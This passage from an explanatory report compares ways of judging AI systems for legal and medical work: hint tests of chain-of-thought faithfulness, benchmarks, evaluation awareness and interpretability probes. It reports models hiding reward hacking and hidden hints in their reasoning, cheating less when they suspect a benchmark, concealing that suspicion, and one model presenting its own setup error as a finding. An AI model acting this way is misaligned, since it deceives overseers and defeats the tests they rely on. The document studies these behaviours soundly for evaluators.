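Supporters accept that this is missing. A lawyer writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* in May argued that AI judges can help clear crowded court dockets only if there is proof that they get the "right" result. He expects the human arbitrators to be especially vigilant because they know they are part of an experiment. They may well be at first, but automation bias could set in later. A Canadian court has already set aside an arbitration award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award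 contains no glaring errors.

A lawyer can do a little testing alone with the association's Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of analysis to predict an outcome from one side's submission. The roofer's lawyer could submit the claim once with the email and once without it. If the predicted award stays the same, she has a reason to prefer a human arbitrator.

### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. A judge who can read it will learn which facts the model relied on only if the text is a *faithful explanation*, one that accurately describes what produced the answer. An explanation can be sensible and relevant without being faithful.

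Researchers test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with something added that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably made the difference. The researchers then look for any mention of it in the reasoning:

*Acknowledgement rate* = switches in which the reasoning admits using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

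Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models began choosing A on new questions and produced arguments for it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

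Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested models trained to reason at length. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint an average of 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Both acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful explanations were also longer on average than its faithful ones, so a judge should not take length as a sign of candour.

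Anthropic's researchers also trained models in settings where an incorrect answer could earn a high score. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Written reasoning can be useful evidence even when the acknowledgement rate is low. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, much as a person can copy an answer. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used hints that took work to decode and found that models almost always wrote out the decoding. For the lisinopril lawsuit, this suggests that a chain of thought is better evidence of how the model calculated the weeks of exposure than of whether a remark by the patient's lawyer influenced the model.

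In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini had such contradictory patterns in 13 percent of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, had them in only 0.04 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfectly consistent here even though it did not mention three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's test. Its reasoning may be fairly trustworthy when nobody is trying to influence it, but in court each side is trying to do so.

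Results also depend on what counts as an admission. *Lie to Me*, an experiment from March 2026, requires more than a mention of the hint. Three AI judges decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model used it as evidence, deferred to it or let it override its own reasoning. A model that mentions the professor's opinion but claims to have checked it independently gets no credit. This rule is sensible because such a claim is misleading if the hint changed the answer. But the judges see at most 4,000 characters of the reasoning, perhaps 700 words, and could miss a later admission.

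The 25 percent figure may not apply to a model released in late 2026, but an expert can repeat the experiment on the system a party wants to use. She could add a line such as "the family's doctor blames the lisinopril" to several hundred medical files, then count how often the system's conclusion changes and how often its report mentions the added line as the reason.

### People reconstruct their reasons too

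To judge machines fairly on these results, we also need to look at people. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch. Many explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the substituted face had. Similarly, in the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions, but their written reasons never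 mentioned it.

A court that rejected every decision-maker with unfaithful explanations would therefore have to reject everyone. Courts can often do without faithful explanations, because a reason may justify a decision even if it did not cause it. An appeal court asks whether the judge's reasons support the result in law, and seldom needs to know what first led her to it. If an AI system's report cites the right dates and research, and the conclusion follows, the report has the same kind of value, and anyone can check it against the file.

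Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation gives the real cause of a decision, matters more for predicting the next case. A hospital may read a hundred excellent explanations from a system that stopped prescription renewals, all citing the patient's pregnancy. If the system actually stopped those renewals because the photograph of the pill bottle was blurred, it will approve a renewal for the next pregnant patient whose photograph is sharp. Human explanations can be unfaithful too, which is one reason supervisors watch a trainee with many patients instead of only asking her how she works.

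### What the person affected can ask for

In a dispute over a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what kind of explanation the law requires. An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. She asked how the assessment had produced that result.

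The judgment of 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, entitles her to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used. A plausible reason devised afterwards would not be enough. The company need not hand over its complete algorithm, which few customers could understand. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests.

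The judges also suggested that it could be appropriate to explain a decision by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, as SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* notes. Suppose the program marked CK down for having had three addresses in two years. The company could rerun the assessment with one address and tell her that it would then have accepted her. She could check whether the three addresses were correct, and argue that moving house is a poor reason to refuse somebody a cheap phone contract.

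This kind of explanation is in effect a paired-case test, so it can be accurate even when nobody can follow the system's reasoning. But the court said only that such an explanation could be appropriate, so companies may find other ways to comply.

It can also mislead. A higher income or a different postcode might have changed CK's result too. A company that preferred not to discuss postcodes could truthfully tell her only about the income. Letting the customer choose some of the changes to test would make that harder.

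## How do AI benchmarks of understanding compare with these tests?

AI researchers usually test a system on hundreds or thousands of short cases, whereas a lawyer can spend an afternoon questioning it about one. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and the published scores let buyers compare systems. Some benchmarks reuse examination papers for doctors or lawyers. Researchers designed others to measure understanding, and the most famous of these closely resembles a paired-case test.

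### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. In his best-known item, a computer reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and has to work out what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. People do this without noticing that the sentence is ambiguous. Levesque thought a machine would need common sense to do it.

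The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so its expected score would be 50 percent. Any other method that ignores the changed word would have the same expected score. An examiner who adds only a pregnancy to a renewal request relies on the same logic.

Levesque's rules also excluded some questions that a program could solve with a trick based on the changed word. In one forbidden example, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, depending on the version. A program could solve it using only the fact that pills can't be pregnant, without any information about why a pregnant woman might stop taking a drug.

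At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, a program had scored 90.1 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) nevertheless concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that solving the sentences was no substitute for common sense, let alone intelligence. They had little reason to play down the achievement, since Davis had written most of the sentences and Kocijan had built the first system to do much better than chance.

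*WinoWhat* (2025), a later study of the same kind of item, notes that some of the sentences were faulty because a program could solve them from word statistics, choosing the answer that appeared more often with the other words in the sentence. It also describes earlier experiments in which small changes, such as a different tense or a synonym, disrupted the models' performance. The challenge could not reveal that weakness because every pair contained a material edit, so it measured something close to correct change but not invariance.

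Marking each sentence separately was also lenient. A program that gets 90 percent of sentences right may get both sentences right in only 80 percent of pairs, if no pair contains more than one error.

But the main problem was that the test was narrow. The successful systems had been trained on similar sentences. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

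In 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's creators whether success on it would, by itself, convince them that a system was intelligent. A medical board should answer that question about any benchmark before it sees the scores, because it is uncomfortable to reject a test only after a machine has passed it.

### What is in a legal or medical benchmark

LegalBench, which Neel Guha and colleagues released in 2023, has 162 tasks covering six kinds of legal work, including spotting an issue, recalling a rule and applying it to facts. In one task, the model reads a description of a piece of evidence and answers yes or no to whether it is hearsay. A program can check most answers against a key, which is quick and cheap. But the hearsay question already includes the legal issue, while the clerk who told Judge Schlegel that his case was moot had to find the issue without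 help.

Newer benchmarks use longer tasks. APEX-Agents, from the recruitment company Mercor, has tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting that would take a professional several hours. In late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5 percent, give or take 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 73.5 percent, give or take 4.9. These ranges overlap, so the leaderboard doesn't show which model is better.

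The GDPx benchmark covers 11 fields, including law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced it in early November, when the best model scored 12 percent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place by the end of the month. A law firm might hand its files to an AI or ban AI altogether, depending on whether it saw only the 75 percent score or only the 12 percent score. Much of the difference between those scores comes from how hard the test-makers chose to make the tasks. GDPx also has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per field if they are divided evenly, which is too few for a precise score in law.

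The best-known medical benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations. For each one, physicians listed what a good reply should or should not do and assigned points to each item. A language model then checks which items apply to the reply. The score for the conversation is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible points.

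This invented list follows the same format for the lisinopril patient:

| The reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her not to rely on the routine renewal and to speak to a clinician today | +10 |
| Explains the risk of lisinopril later in pregnancy | +8 |
| Explains that her blood pressure still needs treatment | +7 |
| Asks for a recent blood-pressure reading | +5 |
| Renews the tablets for 90 days | −10 |

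Suppose one system tells the patient only that she should not take the renewal and should call her doctor today. It scores 10 of 30 points, or 33 percent. Another explains the risk, mentions that she still needs treatment and asks for a reading, but then renews the tablets. It scores 8 + 7 + 5 − 10 = 10 points, also 33 percent. A medical board deciding whether to license a system would want to know which of these replies it gave, and the score doesn't show that. Averaging across conversations hides the difference further, because a drop from full marks to zero in one of 5,000 lowers the overall score by 0.02 of a percentage point.

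The makers of the successor, HealthBench Professional, selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations produced by clinicians. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system and its results on this benchmark, notes that 115 of the tasks include a second message that refines the question. Those tasks resemble real work more than a single exam question does. MDIA's developers still caution that benchmark results can't replace clinical trials led by clinicians.

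### Does the score measure what its name promises?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a test called "clinical reasoning" might mostly measure memory or skill at following formatting instructions. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for qualities nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, carried out the largest check of this kind on language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, searched for those about language-model benchmarks, and had 29 experts review the 445 that qualified. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere. The main counts were:

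| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores at least some answers by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even among the benchmarks that defined their subject, almost half used a definition that other researchers dispute. At least 27 percent included some items because they were easy to get. Such items can suit people but not machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on that contest does not predict how well a model will handle awkward numbers.

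The counts are approximate, even though they are reported with decimals. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so many of the judgments were debatable. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, which leaves out HealthBench and most of what AI companies publish themselves. A benchmark may be good even if its makers offer no evidence that it is valid, but a court can't assume so. More recent checks are not much more reassuring. Of eight benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

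Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and the results of tests of different abilities should not match too closely (*discriminant validity*). If a test of attention to patients' details ranked models exactly as a quiz on drug names did, a board would suspect that the two measured the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both of these standard validity checks to 56 benchmarks.

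Medical benchmarks can rank the same models very differently. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks whose answers a program could check, and 12 of them on open-ended tasks as well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on the checkable tasks but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came fifth on the checkable tasks and first on the open-ended ones. All these models are now out of date, but a hospital that had bought the winner on checkable tasks to write free-text advice would have passed over seven models that ranked higher on open-ended tasks.

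The two lists may measure different skills, or the marking may have affected the second one. Other language models graded the open-ended answers, and the main grader was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Models can favour writing like their own, which would have helped GPT-5.2. But the second grader on many tasks was a Google model, and Gemini still did badly. The program that marked the checkable answers also failed some correct ones at first because they were in the wrong format.

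A test can also have *predictive validity*, meaning that its scores predict results in actual use. Andrew Bean also led a trial in which members of the public used chatbots, and scores on standard medical questions did not predict the results. Results on altered cases also suggest that standard questions lack predictive validity. For example, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues found a gap between MedGemma's exam answers and its attempts to change a case.

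### Leaked questions and perfect scores

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. *Contamination* occurs when test items, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out.

Let *a* be the share of new questions a system would get right, and *c* the share of the benchmark it has memorised. Its score will be about:

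*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If a system has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark and would get 70 percent on new questions, it scores 76 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7). Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it comes from memory.

To find out whether a score reflects contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the test material, someone has to write new questions of the same kind. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and scores fell significantly. Bean and colleagues consider the drop a likely sign of contamination, which they say is likely even when developers act in good faith. Even if no model ever sees the answers, researchers who spend years trying to improve the score on one public test will keep the methods that happen to suit it.

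A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's autumn 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. OpenAI describes these results as the most the tests can measure. Warner and colleagues also consider an older collection of medical question sets mostly saturated.

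Mistakes in the answer key start to matter when scores are near the top of the scale. Warner and colleagues noticed that some new models could correct poor reference answers. If 3 percent of a key is wrong, a doctor who answers everything correctly will score 97 percent, and a system that scores 99 percent has probably memorised some of the mistakes.

Saturation is a bigger problem for researchers than for a licensing board. Researchers want to know which system is best, but a board wants to know which are good enough. Most people who take their driving test seriously should likewise be able to pass it. A saturated benchmark can therefore still help a board reject systems, provided that its questions are valid and the developers haven't trained on them. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* also argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems.

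### Would you accept this from an employee?

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work by giving models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

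*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models performed on 11 tasks in October 2026. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The paper counts that score as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who read only its report would have been misled, as a jury would be by an expert who counted dispensed tablets as swallowed ones.

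A second study in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index. An employer relying on the index would have had no good reason to choose one over the other, despite the 17-point difference at work.

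In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so benchmarks that use a language model to mark the answers may be unreliable.

The finding that no model passed a single task overstates the models' weakness. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks were the ones models still failed. Employees' first drafts also need revision, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The sample is also small, with a dozen or so tasks from one research group and none involving patients or litigants. A hospital or an audit firm could still copy the method with its own files, and would learn more from that than from another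 leaderboard.

### Benchmarks beside examinations and hearings

Examination boards keep their current questions secret, replace them regularly and investigate leaks. Researchers often publish theirs so that others can check and reuse them. Davis published most of the Winograd sentences but has never released 60 of them. Secrecy protects the validity of the score, but it also prevents the other side in a lawsuit from finding a bad question. A judge could let that side's expert read the questions in confidence.

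Leaderboards rank AI systems but rarely set a pass mark, so the top-ranked system may still be unsafe. Many professional examiners set a pass mark by the Angoff method, in which experts estimate the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. If their average estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the pass mark is the sum, 2.1 out of 3. The experts do not consider how candidates rank, and candidates have no say in the mark, whereas AI developers can choose which benchmarks to include in an announcement.

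Most benchmark scores let good answers make up for a disastrous one. In a British driving test, by contrast, one dangerous fault means failure, however well the learner does otherwise. A judge applying Rule 702 can likewise exclude an expert's opinion for using the wrong dates, even if the expert is eminent and the method sound. The makers of a renewal benchmark could easily fix this by marking some items as ones a system must not fail and reporting them separately from the average.

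Unlike a benchmark, a cross-examiner can also follow up on an odd answer. But a public benchmark has one advantage over a secret examination, because an opponent can rerun it, check the company's figure and add items about the disputed facts.

AI benchmarks differ most from these tests in how closely they resemble the job. Residents are assessed while doing the job under supervision, but fewer than a tenth of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most also test only the model, not the whole product that a patient would use. Tests designed around the mistakes that matter for people may look for the wrong mistakes in machines, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is probably being tested.

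### What benchmarks do better

None of this is a good reason to go back to oral examinations alone. An examiner who sees a candidate handle 16 cases and scores 80 percent of them as correct has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, from the usual formula:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share correct and *n* is the number of independent cases. With 5,000 cases and the same share correct, the margin is about 1 point. No hearing or clinical examination comes close to that precision. However, the formula accounts only for chance in which cases were selected, so a large sample will give a precise score even if the questions are the wrong ones.

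Benchmarks also compare systems fairly, which interviews often don't, because every system gets the same items, a confident manner doesn't affect the score, and an outsider can repeat the test. Much of the evidence that models overreact to irrelevant details or change their answers when a patient writes differently came from benchmarks. Paired cases can form a benchmark if researchers keep the pairs and the scoring the same.

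Repeating a test is especially useful for products that change. Having physicians review hundreds of renewals again after each of Doctronic's updates would take weeks. A state could instead keep a private set of 299 varied renewal messages from pregnant patients and test the system on them the night after each update. If the system made no errors, that would support an error rate below 1 percent on similar messages. The state should tell the company only whether the system passed, or the company would gradually learn what was in the messages.

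## What can evidence from inside a model add?

Examinations, hearings and benchmarks show what a system does with a case but not how it arrives at an answer, and the reasons given in its output may not be the real ones. Researchers in *interpretability* try to learn how a model reaches its answers by examining its internal calculations. Institutions need their results only if a system's good behaviour can be misleading, which both philosophers and AI testers think is possible.

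### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass any conversational test of up to an hour, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster and credited the intelligence of its replies to the programmers.

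John Searle had made a related argument a year earlier. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to write replies that a native speaker might have written. The man still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese.

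In practice, nobody could build the lookup table Block describes. If a patient's file answers 300 yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has diabetes, there are 2^300 possible files, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. So a system that keeps giving right answers about files nobody foresaw can't be looking them all up.

Block could accept this reply because he needed his machine to be possible only in principle. The reply also proves less than it seems to, because a one-line filter that stops every message containing the word "pregnant" can handle any number of unforeseen messages. An examiner should worry more about shortcuts like this than about giant tables, and looking inside a model might reveal one. Internal evidence can't answer Searle, whose argument applies to any program, however it is organised, but a medical board can leave his question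 open.

### When a model suspects a test

The practical worry is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A renewal service that could detect the state's test messages might handle them more carefully than real ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In 96 percent of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic reported about 29 percent for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend.

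A model's written output doesn't always show when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72 percent) but disclosed this more often (11 percent of interactions). An examiner who relied on what the models wrote would have missed most of this awareness.

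A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, just as a doctor may guess that a patient is an actor and treat him like anyone else. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

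In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. With the added line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. These results conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding less than they seem to, because a model could infer from the line both that it was being tested and roughly what the test measured. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the result is tentative.

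Evaluation awareness can therefore cause both false passes and false fails. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that it weakens evaluations as evidence and that more capable models will probably hide it better. One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions, and a regulator could use unannounced actors or copies of real renewal messages. Another remedy is to look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model.

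### Reading a fact from the numbers

A language model turns each small piece of text into a long list of numbers, then revises the list through many layers of calculation. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Researchers look in them for *features*, patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a bridge or a pregnancy.

A *probe* is a small separate program that tries to read one fact from the activations. To build a probe for pregnancy, researchers would run the model on many messages, label each one by whether the patient is pregnant, and record the activations. They would then fit a list of weights, **w**, and a constant, *b*, so that the following score is positive for pregnant patients and negative for others:

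**w** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list of activations. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let **w** be (2, −1) and *b* be −1. A message with activations (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe reports a pregnancy. A message with activations (1, 2) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 − 1 = −1, so the probe doesn't report one. The researchers then check the probe on messages they didn't use to build it.

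If every negative example is a message about an unrelated subject, such as a sprained ankle, the probe may detect any mention of pregnancy, including one by a man whose sister is pregnant. To prevent this, the researchers would need to include messages like his among the negative examples.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes that could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts inside Llama-3.3-70B, an older model. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial. But a probe shows only that information is present. The model may not use it, just as a hospital's computer may hold a note of a patient's pregnancy that no doctor opens.

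### Changing the numbers to see what happens

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output, which is called an *intervention*. In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. They set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answers that it has no physical form, but with this change it answered that it was the bridge.

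That experiment shows that the feature can affect the output at a strength that never occurs in ordinary use. A more informative experiment used a small model called Othello-GPT. Its developers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which a single move can flip many discs. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves even in openings the developers had withheld from training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how two teams looked for a representation of the board inside the model.

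The first team's simple probes failed to find the black and white discs, but more complicated ones found them with error rates as low as 1.7 percent. The second team looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and its simple probes read every square almost perfectly. An examiner who had stopped after the first failure would have wrongly concluded that the model kept no simple record of the board.

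Both teams then edited the model's activations to flip or erase a disc on its internal board. The model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, so it was using its record of the board to choose moves.

The same method could help explain why a renewal service wrongly approved lisinopril for a pregnant patient. If a reliable probe finds no sign of the pregnancy, the system failed to register it. If the probe does find it, but suppressing or strengthening that signal doesn't change the answer, the system registered the pregnancy but didn't act on it. A paired-case test can't distinguish these failures because the decision stays the same in both, but the developer may need a different repair for each.

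Interventions could also test for evaluation awareness. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic has looked for unspoken awareness in the activations of a Mythos model and studied the effect of suppressing it. If a system's pass rate fell when researchers suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested, a board would have reason to distrust the original score. The researchers would also need to suppress unrelated features by the same amount for comparison, because disturbing a model's calculations in almost any way can make it perform worse.

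### A patient with signs of pre-eclampsia

Probes look for facts the researcher has already thought of. *Attribution graphs* are meant to reveal steps that nobody guessed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The method works like this:

1. The researchers build a *replacement model*, a partial copy in which some 30 million features stand in for components that are hard to interpret.
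2. They give it a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer.
3. They discard the weak connections and group related features by hand under labels such as "pregnancy".
4. They return to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In their medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162 over 98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances, with protein in the urine as its second choice. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

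The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but the model activated features that are normally active when a text discusses it. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing explanation, were also active. The pre-eclampsia features then promoted the two symptoms the model suggested.

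When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that, on this prompt, the model represented the likely diagnosis internally and used it to choose a question. It also supports the model's own explanation, which named pre-eclampsia. An examiner who only deleted the mention of pregnancy from the prompt might also have seen the question change, but could not have told whether the model had reached a diagnosis before choosing it.

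The experiment doesn't show that the model would do the same for a patient with vaguer symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn that it is no reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. They also chose this case because their method worked on it. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

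In a less clear example, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, an excellent question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The model's features for heart failure drew on his swollen ankles and breathlessness, but those for the loss of blood supply drew only weakly on any symptom in the prompt. An examiner marking the answer would have given it full credit, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or reached the question some other way.

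The method also does not explain *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to carry information from earlier words to the place where it is forming its reply. The replacement model instead copies the original's attention patterns. This gap matters for long files. If a renewal service overlooks a pregnancy because it gave too little attention to the last line of a message, the graph might show that the pregnancy had no effect, but not why.

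### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher at a Swiss technical university and a philosopher, use such findings to argue that language models have some forms of understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they separate three levels:

| Level | What the model has | What it might do in a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature for many descriptions of the same thing | Treat "nine weeks pregnant" and "my first scan is on Tuesday" alike |
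| State of the world | Connections between features that represent facts, some of which it updates | Register that a patient was pregnant in March and gave birth in September |
| Principled | One procedure that covers many cases | Apply the pregnancy warning to enalapril without having memorised it |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the paper's example of the first level, and Othello-GPT's changing board is an example of the second. Understanding a particular case depends heavily on the second level, because the facts are often new to the model and may change from page to page in the file.

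For the third level, they use a small model that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, as a clock adds hours on a loop of 12. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The model first memorised its practice sums and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the practice sums, it began to get almost all the new ones right. A test that reused the practice sums would have missed this change, because the model's score on them had been nearly perfect for most of that time.

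Researchers worked out what it had learned. It turned each number into an angle, with 113 making a full circle, and added the angles. To choose an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, it scored every candidate by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where *k* is the number of times the angle goes round the circle. For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, the bracket equals 113, so the cosine is 1, the highest possible score. When *k* is 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close. When *k* is 40, it scores −0.61, but some numbers further away score nearly 1. The model combined five values of *k*, so that only the right answer scored high on all of them.

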